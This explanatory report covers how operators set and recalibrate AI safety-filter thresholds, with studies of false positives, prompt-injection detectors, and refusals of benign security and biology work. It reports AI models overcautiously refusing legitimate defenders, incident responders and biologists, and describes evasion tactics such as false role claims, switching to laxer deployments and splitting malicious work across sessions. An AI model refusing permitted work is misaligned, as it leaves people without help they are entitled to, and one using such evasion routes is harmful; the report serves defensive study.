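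Vertex uses both scores by default and blocks when either one reaches the chosen level. This is closer to the cost rule but doesn't multiply the two scores, so the filter can block a request that is almost certainly objectionable but only mildly so. Thresholds set in the Google Cloud console, rather than through the API, use probability alone.

Some settings control which text the filter reads, based on where the text comes from, without changing the threshold or the rules. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes how an application can have the filter check only the user's input and skip system instructions, search results and earlier conversation. On Azure, operators can set different controls for what a user asks an AI agent, what the agent sends to a tool, what the tool returns and what the user sees. In Microsoft's example, the filter checks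 the user's query and the final answer for violence but ignores everything between them. These settings can remove many false positives from retrieved documents, but the filter will miss anything harmful in the text it skips.

### Filters that read a written policy

An operator whose field doesn't fit the provider's categories can use a filter that takes its rules at run time. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a language model that takes a written policy along with the content and reasons about whether the content violates the policy before classifying it. The history site could use a policy that permits accounts of genocide and forbids instructions for violence. The operator can then change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

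Cloudflare, a company that screens traffic to websites, offers a simpler version. Its customers can define up to 20 topics, each in a phrase of at most 50 characters. A general-purpose classifier scores every prompt for its relevance to each phrase, and the customer writes a rule that acts on the score. Cloudflare's *Unsafe and custom topic detection* shows how much the wording matters, though with the vendor's own illustrations rather than measured error rates. The topic "financial advice" matches "Our finance team just finished the Q3 report", while "seeking financial advice" does not match that sentence but still matches a question about index funds.

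Cloudflare separates the two kinds of adjustment. Customers change the rule by rewriting the phrase, and they move the threshold by changing the score in their own rule. Cloudflare calls a rule that acts on scores below 20 strict and one that acts on scores below 50 permissive. "Strict" refers to how close the match has to be, so the permissive rule acts on every prompt that the strict rule does and on others too.

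Thresholds are harder to adjust on gpt-oss-safeguard. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) used the probability of an "unsafe" verdict as the score and tried to set a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts. The scores were so close to 1 that the threshold had to be within a hundred-millionth of 1, where numerical noise decided some verdicts. The verdict changed between runs for 17% to 25% of requests, so Karne took the majority vote of three runs. When Karne aimed for false-positive rates of 5% and 10%, the actual rates were 4.0% and 7.2%.

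Chegini and colleagues found the same overconfidence in other filters that reason before giving a verdict. Rewording the policy may be the only practical way to adjust such a filter. But a new wording can shift every score, so the operator has to measure the false-positive rate again after each edit.

### Whether a threshold carries over

Operators often take a threshold from a test set, a vendor or an earlier product. The false-positive rate stays the same only if benign requests in the new deployment get about the same scores as before.

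Karne set seven filters, including Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, to flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chatbot conversations. Thresholds set to flag 1% of the LMSYS prompts flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat prompts. Karne prepared both sets in the same way, but 46% of the WildChat prompts are in English, compared with 79% of the LMSYS prompts. Also, 28% of the LMSYS prompts contain markers in place of removed personal information. Either difference could account for part of the gap.

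False positives can rise even more when a filter moves from curated prompts to real users' prompts. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity, along with a simpler one based on how unusual the text is. They set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts in Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and then applied it to ToxicChat, a set of real users' prompts. A detector called MTK, which compares a prompt with stored benign and malicious examples, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the benign ToxicChat prompts, depending on which of four language models it was protecting. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the 5% target.

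Some of this could be due to chance, because the team used only 200 Dolly prompts to set each threshold. But they calculated that chance alone could plausibly push the false-positive rate up to about 9%, and most combinations on ToxicChat exceeded that. They also recalibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat and got lower false-positive rates than with Dolly, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number.

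The test was somewhat unfair to two detectors, MTK and a linear probe. Both had used other Dolly prompts as examples of benign text, so new Dolly prompts scored as especially safe and the threshold was set too low. But detectors that had never used Dolly mostly exceeded the budget too. Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still not exactly. This fits Karne's smaller error between two sets of real conversations.

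Recalibrating MTK on ToxicChat brought its false-positive rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also lowered recall, part of which had depended on the extra false positives. Average recall across 12 families of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0% with Llama 2 as the protected model, and from 93.3% to 74.2% with Llama 3. Anyone who had assumed that the recall from the curated test would hold at a 5% false-positive rate would have overestimated the detector's performance on real traffic.

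The bell curves from the worked example show why this happens. The coding assistant's threshold of 2.27 gives a false-positive rate of 1.2% when benign scores have a mean of 0. Suppose the operator offers the same assistant to a security team whose honest work looks more like an attack, so that the mean benign score is 1. The same threshold now blocks 10% of benign requests. Raising it to 3.27 restores the 1.2%, but recall falls from 77% to 39% because benign and harmful scores are now closer together. If costs and the base rate haven't changed, the cost rule gives a similar threshold, 3.15. Serving this group with this classifier therefore means accepting lower recall, since the old threshold keeps recall at 77% only by blocking many more benign requests.

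Both papers tested research setups and open models, and the four models that Tehabsim and colleagues protected are small and old. A commercial filter might transfer better to new deployments, but the two papers' results are still a good reason to treat any inherited threshold as a starting guess.

### Training a separate detector for each domain

In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) trained a separate detector for each of three products: assistants for Python programming, movies and stocks. The detectors look for prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that override the application's own. Training them separately was an attempt to distinguish benign from harmful requests more accurately, instead of moving a threshold.

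Kholkar and Ahuja used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write the examples. Each malicious example begins with a request that suits the product, continues with an innocuous phrase and ends with the attack. One begins with a request for a binary search in Python and ends with a request for a function that extracts environment variables, which often hold passwords. The benign examples have the same structure but contain words that tend to set off detectors. They trained each detector on examples from its own product and on 26 public datasets.

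On their own test sets, the three detectors missed at most 0.15% of attacks and flagged at most 2.05% of benign prompts. InjecGuard, a general detector built from the same public datasets, missed 99.84% of the attacks on the stocks assistant and flagged 99.12% of the benign prompts. Changing InjecGuard's threshold would not fix this, because it scored nearly all the benign prompts as more likely to be attacks than the actual attacks.

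That comparison makes the general detector look worse than it would on ordinary traffic. Kholkar and Ahuja put trigger words into the benign prompts and had GPT-4o reword the attacks to avoid them, so a detector that relied on those words would misclassify almost every prompt. They also trained their own detectors on examples from the same generator. On an outside set of benign prompts with trigger words, their approach scored 79.0% accuracy, below InjecGuard's 87.3%. On an outside set of injection attacks, it scored only 54.8%.

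CAPTURE gives one pair of error rates for each detector, not results across a range of thresholds, so it doesn't show how much recalibration alone would have achieved. It suggests that a few dozen real questions from a product, expanded by a language model, can be enough to train a detector for it. Kholkar and Ahuja started with 30 training questions in each domain. The operator must then maintain an additional model for every product, and each model still needs a threshold.

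### How to recalibrate

An operator with a false-positive budget and a filter that returns graded scores can set the threshold for one deployment by following these steps.

1. Collect a random sample of requests from that deployment. The sample should cover several weeks and every language and source of text that the filter will read. While collecting it, the operator should run the filter without blocking, because users who hit a block rephrase their requests or leave, which distorts the sample. Bedrock has a detect mode for this, which AWS recommends for trying out different strengths. Azure's equivalent for the four harm categories needs approval.

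2. Label the sample and remove the harmful requests. Reviewers should take most care with the highest-scoring requests, because those determine the threshold. If they leave harmful requests in, the threshold will be too high and the filter will miss more misuse. If they remove honest requests that merely look bad, the threshold will be too low and the filter will exceed its budget. Hiding the scores from the reviewers makes the second mistake less likely.

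3. Divide the benign requests into two groups, keeping all of each user's requests in the same group. Use one group to set the threshold and the other to check it.

4. Set the threshold at the budget's quantile. Tehabsim and colleagues write this as τ = Q₁₋α, where α is the budget and Q₁₋α is the score that a fraction α of the benign requests exceed. With 10,000 benign requests and a 1% budget, the operator sorts the scores and takes the 101st highest. The filter then acts on anything above it, which in this sample is 100 requests (fewer if several scores are tied).

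5. Measure recall at the new threshold on a separate set of harmful examples, and look at each type of attack individually. The set should include attacks disguised as the product's normal work, like those in CAPTURE.

6. Repeat the process after any change to the model, the filter, the policy text or the people using the service.

Testing each type of attack separately matters because an average can hide near-total failure on one type. In the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, the recalibrated MTK caught 74.2% of attacks on Llama 3 on average, but only 0.2% of those that add a specially chosen string to a harmful request. On Llama 2, recall on the same family of attacks rose from 11% to 100% as the false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. An operator who saw that gain might well accept the slightly higher false-positive rate.

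The last step is easy to forget when the provider makes the change. Google keeps the adjustable filter fixed for each released model but may alter it for the next one, so upgrading the model can also change the filter. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for the four harms on eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others, so an operator who opens a service in a new country should recalibrate even if no software has changed.

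Many operators can't set a threshold at an exact quantile because their provider offers only three or four settings. They can still collect and label a sample, measure the false-positive rate at each setting, and choose the strictest one that stays within the false-positive budget.

### How large the sample has to be

If a filter's true false-positive rate is p, the chance that it flags none of n independent benign prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with seeing no flags:

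p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3/n.

If a filter flags none of 3,000 benign prompts, we can say with 95% confidence only that its false positive rate is below about 0.1%. A service that handles a million benign requests a day could still be blocking up to 1,000 of them. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 benign prompts without a single flag. CAPTURE reports 171 benign prompts for validation and testing, and flagging none of them would only show that the rate is below about 1.7%.

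Operators should plan to test more than the minimum of 3,000 prompts. A filter with a true rate of 0.05%, half of a 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of producing no flags in a test of that size. With one flag, the operator needs about 4,700 prompts to support the same claim, and with two flags about 6,300. The operator should choose the sample size in advance, because adding prompts until the result looks good makes a filter more likely to pass by luck.

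Setting a threshold also takes more data than the quantile rule suggests. With 10,000 benign prompts and a 0.1% budget, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. The true false-positive rate will usually be between 0.05% and 0.18%, so the filter could flag nearly twice as many benign prompts as the budget allows, even if traffic doesn't change. With only 1,000 prompts, a single odd request determines the threshold.

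The formula assumes that prompts are independent. Three thousand prompts from 60 heavy users contain much less information than the same number from 3,000 users, because requests from the same user tend to be similar.

A random sample may also contain very little from the field the operator cares about. If 2% of traffic is about biology, 3,000 prompts include about 60 biology questions. If none of those is flagged, the operator can conclude only that the rate for biology is below about 5%. To make the 0.1% claim for biologists, the operator would need to collect 3,000 biology prompts. Most of the labelling budget should probably go to these prompts.

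Measuring recall requires a separate sample of harmful examples. If a filter catches 90 out of 100, its true recall on similar examples is probably between 83% and 94%.

### Misusers can choose the laxest deployment

The main security objection to local thresholds is that attackers can move to a deployment with a weaker filter. Suppose the office and biology assistants from the worked example run on the same model. If the biology assistant blocks a request, an attacker can send it to the office assistant, which misses half of all misuse. The strict threshold then protects only against people who don't know about the other service or can't access it.

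When misusers move to the service with the laxer filter, they also raise its base rate of misuse, which weakens the case for its higher threshold. If misuse at the office assistant rose from 1 in 100,000 requests to 1 in 10,000, the best threshold would fall from 3.04 to 2.27. Different thresholds make sense only if misusers can't easily move between services.

An attacker can also stay on a strictly filtered deployment and falsely claim to work in a field that warrants a looser filter. Typing "I am a nurse on a toxicology ward" takes a few seconds. If such a claim is enough to loosen the filter, attackers will learn to include one, and the strict threshold will apply only to users who don't.

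Operators can keep false claims from changing the filter by fixing the setting outside the text of the request. On Azure, the deployment or the request header determines the configuration, so nothing a user types in the prompt can alter it. Microsoft also requires an account-owner role to create or configure these controls. However, the protection depends on the operator's own software. If an application lets a user's browser set the header, the user can choose among the configurations the operator has saved. Azure operators also need to check their agents, because an agent's configuration overrides the underlying model's, even when the model's is stricter.

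Labels for the source of text need the same protection. If a filter treats retrieved documents differently from users' requests, an attacker will try to make one look like the other. Azure uses markers to show where a document begins and ends. Microsoft advises developers to convert certain characters in unvetted documents into codes so that its safety system can read the structure correctly. The application has to add the markers itself, based on where the text really came from.

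Locking the filter setting does not stop people from using a deployment that already has loose filters, or from opening an account and becoming operators themselves. Providers can limit this by keeping some protections outside operators' control, as Google does for content that endangers children. Switching between deployments matters less for milder harms. For example, an adult who moves from a children's app to a game that allows violent dialogue gains nothing dangerous.

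If one service that anyone can join has a lax filter for weapons or serious cyberattacks, that may be enough to make the strict filters on other services ineffective. An operator who wants a looser threshold in these domains has to control who gets access, which is the purpose of access tiers.

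## Benign requests that look malicious

Look-alikes are benign requests that share words, form or subject with malicious ones. They are a large part of why the scores of benign and harmful requests overlap, and security staff and biologists send many of them.

### Four kinds of look-alike

Some requests resemble misuse only in their wording. "What's the quickest way to kill a mosquito?" contains a verb that also appears in requests about killing people. "Can I ignore this warning in my code?" contains a word common in prompt injections, which often tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Both questions are clearly harmless when read in full.

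Other requests share a technique with misuse but have a different aim. An office administrator might ask for a script that tries the factory-set password on every printer in the building, to find those that still use it. An intruder on the same network would want the same script. The administrator's request is benign because the administrator is responsible for the printers, but the text of a request may leave out who is responsible or state it falsely.

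People also quote or analyse harmful material. For example, a teacher might paste in a scam email and ask which phrases should make pupils suspicious. Most of the input is then a real scam, and only the question shows that the teacher isn't running one.

Some benign requests look malicious because they involve dual-use science. A food-safety researcher might want a protein that sticks to a bacterial toxin, for a test that detects spoiled food. Some of what the researcher needs to know about the toxin would also interest a poisoner.

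A more careful reader could tell from the text alone that the mosquito question and the scam email request are benign. But two people with opposite aims could send identical requests about the password script or the toxin, and no classifier that sees only the text can tell them apart.

### How a filter learns words instead of acts

Filters learn from examples labelled benign or harmful, and training rewards the use of any feature that separates the two groups. Suppose "ignore" appears in 30% of the prompt injections in a training set but only 0.5% of the benign prompts. If half the examples are injections, a prompt containing the word is an injection 98% of the time. A filter that treats the word as near-proof of an injection will do well on test data from the same source, even if it has learned nothing about what an injection does.

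Treating the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack fails when the benign text changes. Suppose programmers start using the filter, and 5% of their benign prompts mention ignoring a file or a warning. If one prompt in 10,000 is an injection, the filter flags every prompt containing "ignore", although only about one in 1,700 of them is an attack.

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, found signs of this shortcut in an injection detector called ProtectAIv2. When they gave it a question about ignoring a warning in code, the detector's attention (the weight it gives to each word) focused on "ignore", and it classified the question as an attack. Attention is only a rough guide to what causes a verdict, so they also ran a more direct check on a detector they trained themselves, feeding it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A lone token can't be an attack, so any token the detector flags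 reveals a learned bias. They used the flagged tokens to write extra benign training examples.

Filters built on larger language models can also react to fragments. *Safety Reconstructed* revealed prompts to several filters a piece at a time and rescored them after each piece. Scores often jumped from low to near-certain when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, and moving that phrase within the prompt could reverse the verdict. A single phrase can sometimes justify such a jump, but scores also jumped at phrases that were harmless in context.

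### Tests built from trigger words

Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject to measure how often such words cause false positives. They ranked words by how common they were in ordinary prompts and, separately, in prompt injections. For each word w they calculated

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w),

where R_b is the word's rank in the benign prompts and R_m its rank in the malicious ones. A word that ranks 900th in ordinary prompts and 40th in injections would score 860, which makes it a candidate trigger word. The language model GPT-4o-mini then removed candidates with no particular link to attacks, and three people with security expertise scored the rest. The final list had 113 words.

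GPT-4o-mini also wrote 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three of these words. Li and Liu checked by hand that none contained an attack, so every flag is a false positive. Each of the four open detectors they tested flagged more than 40% of the sentences. Two other filters, the commercial LakeraGuard and Meta's Llama Guard 3, flagged far fewer of the NotInject sentences but were weaker at catching attacks.

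*Safety Reconstructed* tested eight filters for harmful content on the same sentences and grouped the false positives by number of trigger words. One is the paper's own LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text.

| Filter | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
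| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Six of the eight filters flagged more sentences with three trigger words than with one, as we would expect if each trigger word raises the score. However, most of these increases were one to four sentences out of 113. Only Granite Guardian's increase, from two sentences to twelve, is large enough to be convincing by itself.

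These rates are far below those of 2024, but the difference doesn't show that filters have improved. The detectors that did badly in Li and Liu's tests screen for prompt injection, and NotInject's trigger words come from prompt injections. The eight filters in the table screen for content such as violence and hate speech, so different words should trigger them.

These filters flag harmless prompts more often when the prompts sound violent or criminal. *Safety Reconstructed* also reports results on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound unsafe, such as a question about killing a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23% of them, and the smallest version of Granite Guardian flagged 72%.

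### Benign text from real sources

A language model wrote NotInject's sentences, and real users may write differently. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) therefore tested injection detectors on security-related benign text from public collections, as well as on benign text written to resemble attacks. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect) but flagged about a third of the benign public text.

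Moving the threshold didn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim trained three detector designs and tried the full range of thresholds on each, but none kept F1 at 0.95 or higher while flagging at most 10% of this text. At their most favourable thresholds, the two designs based on small language models still flagged an average of 23% (DeBERTa) and 28% (DistilBERT). A much simpler design, which weights individual words by how distinctive they are, flagged 24%. The language models can use context, but here they had little or no advantage over a method that mostly counts words.

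A filter can also learn a shortcut from the form of a text. When Shire and Kim broke down the false positives, the strongest factor was whether the text was structured like an injection. The collection the text came from had a smaller, separate effect. Subject matter can also cause false positives. The word-weighting detector flagged 25% of benign legal text, with no change in recall.

Shire and Kim also found that training on made-up look-alikes nearly eliminated false positives on other made-up look-alikes, but the false-positive rate on text from public collections remained far above 10%. A developer who tests a repaired filter only on made-up examples could easily conclude that the problem is gone.

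### Refused requests from student defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI, 2026) examined 2,390 real requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. The study counted refusals by three models from 2024, not blocks by a separate filter.

All the requests came from defenders, and the models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 6.6%. By task, the refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening (securing a system's configuration), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment and 18.9% for incident response. The models refused no log-analysis requests.

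The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of 11 attack words, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of requests that didn't, which makes refusal 2.72 times as likely when such a word was present. But these percentages imply that only about 118 of the 2,390 requests contained an attack word, and that about 255 of the 291 refused requests contained none.

Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. Predictions based only on whether a request contained attack words or a claim of authorisation were little better than guessing, scoring 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on a numerical representation of the whole request scored 0.827. The models seem to have learned to avoid requests that resemble harmful ones in overall meaning. This is more sophisticated than matching words, but it still leads them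 to refuse requests from defenders, who work on the same things as attackers.

Some students told the models they were authorised, for example by saying they were on the "blue team", the defending side. The models refused 21.8% of these requests and 11.6% of the rest. Among requests containing an attack word, they refused 50.0% of those that claimed authorisation and 28.7% of those that didn't. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification may signal that a request is sensitive, or may resemble a jailbreak, since attackers often claim to be authorised.

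The evidence that claiming authorisation backfires is weaker than those figures make it look. Judging by the published percentages, the 50.0% figure is based on only about ten requests. Students may also have mentioned their role mainly when they knew a request would look suspicious, in which case the claim would be correlated with refusals without causing them.

The team tested this by rewriting requests without the claim, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But the paper describes rewriting requests that models had already refused. A model's answers vary between attempts, so some of those requests would probably have succeeded on a second try without any change. The study gives defenders good reason not to rely on stating their role, but only modest evidence that doing so hurts them.

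The reported refusal rates are probably overestimates. The team counted refusals by automatically searching answers for typical phrases. In a sample of 200 answers, this method classified 50% as refusals, while human reviewers classified 35% as refusals. One of the phrases was "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. The count also combines outright refusals with deflections and vague answers, although *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) describes the 12.2% as outright refusals.

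The zero for log analysis is also partly a result of the method. The team put each request in the first category whose keywords it matched, and checked log analysis last. A student's request for help searching logs for signs of a breach would therefore count as incident response.

### Log analysis in a real incident

Logs of an attack contain the attacker's commands, so a request to analyse them includes a lot of quoted harmful material. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its security team wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The team first tried commercial models, but the models' safeguards could not "distinguish an incident responder from an attacker", so they blocked the requests.

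*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the blocked models as Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own hardware, and finished the analysis in hours. The team says this would usually take days.

Hugging Face said the episode was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. But its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) that it was dangerous to rely on the leading US companies' models for defence during an attack.

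*The safety penalty*, an August essay by Cisco's security research group Talos, retells the case and recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep a fallback model under their own control. Talos also says the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response, though Hugging Face's account doesn't mention a delay.

Cisco Talos also ran into this problem in the experiment described in its *Choose your fighter*. AI agents examined 80,054 log records and judged whether they were real or synthetic. Talos had generated the records but told the agents they might be real. In early tests, safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts with Claude Fable, including all eight at the highest reasoning setting, even though Talos' account had relaxed safeguards for recognised security professionals. Talos left the model out of the main experiment. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed every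 scheduled round at all six of its reasoning settings, with a limited number of retries allowed.

The length of an agent's work may explain part of this. An agent reads logs in many steps, so a filter that checks each step has many chances to make a mistake. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, a run of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one. Longer runs at higher reasoning settings would fail more often. Claude Sonnet 5's results fit this pattern, with no safeguard failures or refusals at the low and medium settings, then one, four and five at the next three settings. Talos didn't test this explanation.

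All 31 Fable attempts used the same logs and the same task, so 21 out of 31 is not a general block rate for log analysis. Still, the result shows why the absence of blocks in the student competition offers little reassurance to a professional team whose agents read whole logs.

### Biology prompts matched by risk

A high refusal rate on biology questions could mean that a model is overcautious or that the questions are dangerous. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, tried to separate the two by changing only the subject of a task. The benchmark has 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. In one set, the prompts ask for a protein that binds tightly to a human protein (benign), a target from the tuberculosis bacterium (borderline), or a staphylococcal toxin that US authorities regulate (dual-use). Official risk classifications and database labels determine each prompt's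 tier.

The team gave all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% for models such as Amazon Nova Pro to about 95% for Kimi K2.6. Neither extreme shows good judgement. Because the three tiers are the same size, a model that refuses 95% of all the prompts must refuse at least 85% of the benign ones, and one that refuses under 1% must answer at least 97% of the dual-use ones.

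Weidener and colleagues used Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones, to measure how well a model distinguishes the two tiers. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions. It was no better at detecting dual-use prompts, so the drop came from refusing more benign ones.

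A separate set contains 15 requests with openly harmful aims, and a well-calibrated model should refuse nearly all of them. Eight models refused at least 95% of the time. Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused about 1% of the time, and Amazon Nova Pro refused 9%. Llama, DeepSeek and Nova Pro also refused least often on the main benchmark, so they are helpful to biologists but provide almost no protection against misuse.

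Youden's J is an imperfect measure of good judgement. A model scores higher on it by refusing the dual-use prompts in the main benchmark, even though these describe legitimate research. A protein that binds a toxin, for example, could be useful in a diagnostic test or an antidote. J also gives refusals in the two tiers equal weight, whereas the cost rule would weight them by the base rate and how bad each error is. J doesn't account for partial help either, though nine of the 18 models in this part of the analysis often answered dual-use prompts with caveats and left out important details.

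Some of these refusals probably came from filters rather than the models. On the 15 openly harmful prompts, every refusal from Anthropic's four models was a content-filter block. When the team varied the instructions given to the models before each question, refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models tested, and by between 26.7 and 86.7 points for the three models from other companies. We would expect this if a separate filter determined most of the outcomes for Anthropic's models. A biologist comparing models on RefusalBench is therefore partly comparing the services that companies offer them through, and a change to a filter could alter the ranking even if the models stayed the same.

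### From benchmark rates to real traffic

Benchmark designers choose benign requests that look malicious because they are hard to classify, so a filter's false-positive rate is much higher on them than on ordinary traffic. Shire and Kim warn that the rates they report come from stress tests and don't estimate what users would experience.

An operator can roughly estimate a filter's overall false-positive rate from the share of benign traffic that is look-alikes. Suppose the filter flags a third of look-alikes and 0.1% of other benign requests. If look-alikes make up 1% of benign traffic, the overall rate is about 0.4%. For a security team whose benign requests are 40% look-alikes, the rate is about 13%. The estimate becomes less reliable the more the benchmark's look-alikes differ from the team's own, and PIDS-Bench shows how much this difference can matter.

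The student competition's requests are closer to real traffic because they came from actual work. Only about 5% of them contained one of the 11 attack words, so a benchmark made entirely of sentences with trigger words would badly misrepresent even these users.

A filter can also easily achieve a low false-positive rate on look-alikes by catching very little. One that never flags anything would score perfectly on NotInject. ShieldGemma made no mistakes on NotInject, and its largest version flagged only 2% of PHTest, the lowest rate of any filter in that comparison. But the same version had an average F1 of 0.36 on six datasets that mix safe and unsafe content. LLaDA-Guard flagged 12% of PHTest and had an average F1 of 0.85.

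ShieldGemma's results depend partly on its threshold. *Safety Reconstructed* used a 50% threshold for every filter. On one dataset, the smallest ShieldGemma ranked unsafe content above safe content quite well but had an F1 of only 0.26, which suggests that few unsafe items scored above 50%. A lower threshold would catch more of them but could also flag benign requests that look malicious.

A fairer comparison would set each filter's threshold so that all catch the same share of harmful requests, then count their false positives on look-alikes. The harmful requests should come from the same field as the look-alikes. Otherwise, a filter that allowed every question about malware could do well by catching hate speech.

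## Classifying intent

Intent classification means judging the purpose of a request rather than its topic. Done well, it would allow requests from a teacher who pastes in a scam email or a person who wants to kill a mosquito. It can't distinguish between people who send the same words with opposite aims.

### Topic, act, purpose and intent

Suppose the office administrator's printer request reads: "Write a script that tries the factory-set password on every printer in our building, so I can find the ones that still use it." A filter could judge this request by its topic, the requested action, the user's stated purpose or the user's actual intent.

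| | In this request | Can a filter observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Printers, passwords and network security | Yes, in the text |
| Requested act | Writing a program that tries to log in to many devices | Usually in the text, and more clearly in the reply |
| Stated purpose | Finding printers that need a new password | It can see the claim but not whether the claim is true |
| Actual intent | Securing the printers, or breaking into them | No, it can only look for evidence |

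A filter that blocked the topic of default printer passwords would stop someone asking why printers come with them. A filter that blocked only requests for help logging in with those passwords would allow that question, but it would also stop an administrator who needs to get into their own company's printers. If the filter also considered the stated purpose, it could allow the administrator's request and block one from someone who says the printers belong to a rival company. But an intruder could get through by copying the administrator's request word for word.

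"Intent" often means the purpose a prompt states or implies. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) had a language model label ChatGPT prompts as benign, dual-use or malicious from the prompt alone. A prompt counted as malicious if it stated or strongly implied harmful intent, and as dual-use if the intent was unclear. They note that the labels lean conservative, with some arguably dual-use prompts marked malicious.

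Stating a purpose doesn't reliably help honest users either. In Scale AI's study of student defenders, models were more likely to refuse requests that claimed authorisation than requests that didn't.

### Why some requests cannot be separated

A short argument sets a limit on what any intent classifier can do:

1. A filter sees only text and account data.
2. Some benign and malicious users send the same text and have similar account records.
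3. So no classifier can separate those users, and the threshold only decides who bears the error.

A filter has no basis for scoring identical inputs differently. If 99 administrators and one intruder send the printer request with similar records, the filter can block all 100 or none of them. Blocking half at random would stop half of the administrators and have an even chance of stopping the intruder. Within such a group, the expected recall equals the false-positive rate.

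Intent classification can still be useful despite this argument. Suppose 30% of harmful requests are indistinguishable from some benign ones, and those benign ones make up 2% of all benign requests. An otherwise perfect classifier could catch the other 70% of harmful requests with no false positives. To catch the rest, it would have to flag that 2% of benign requests too. If false positives were limited to 0.5% of benign requests, it could flag at most a random quarter of the indistinguishable group, which would raise the share of harmful requests caught to 77.5%.

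Real filters usually perform well below such a limit, so a developer can often keep reducing both kinds of error for a long time before reaching it. How soon the limit matters depends on the size of the group of indistinguishable requests, which varies with the field and with how much information the filter has.

### What conversations and account history reveal

A filter can use only text and account data, but the text can include much more than one prompt. The earlier conversation might contain a list of the administrator's own printers. The reply might show whether the script only reports default passwords or also changes settings. The account's history might show months of office support work.

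Each piece of evidence changes the probability that a user means harm. Suppose one in 100 users who send a certain request means harm, and half of the harmful users and 1% of the honest ones have previously asked how to avoid being noticed on a network. Finding such a question in a user's history raises the probability of harm from 1% to about 34%. Finding none lowers it to about 0.5%. But if attackers learn to use a new account for each request, a history without such a question will be almost no evidence that a user is honest.

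Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives examples of both. One user claimed to be an equipment manufacturer in the US defence sector, but a wider investigation led Anthropic to conclude that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer. Another user was buying goods for Russian government and defence customers, and Anthropic says the quote requests, tender documents and supplier searches each seemed mundane on their own.

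Dividing up the work also weakens a filter that judges one request at a time. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic says its safeguards were less consistent when the same user split the work into smaller tasks across sessions. A filter that tracks whole projects would have a better chance of catching such work, but it would also collect and compare much more of what honest users write.

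### The biology accounts that Anthropic closed

The same publication describes five biology cases in which Anthropic closed accounts though it could not determine what the users intended. The work involved chikungunya virus, bird flu, orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox), venom molecules and redesigned toxins. The users were working scientists, and Anthropic wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm".

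In May 2026, Anthropic's biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes severe pain and fever, in ways that affect how it spreads and evades the immune system. Such research could help scientists develop vaccines or could make the virus more dangerous. The application described civilian researchers, but the work would take place at a military research institute.

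That combination led Anthropic to investigate further. It found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. The platform disguised where its traffic came from and used a service that doesn't retain the content of requests, so investigators had less history to examine.

In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, covering study design, data analysis and the interpretation of experiments. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, reports that the work appeared to be at an early planning stage. Even after investigating, Anthropic could say only that the research was dual-use.

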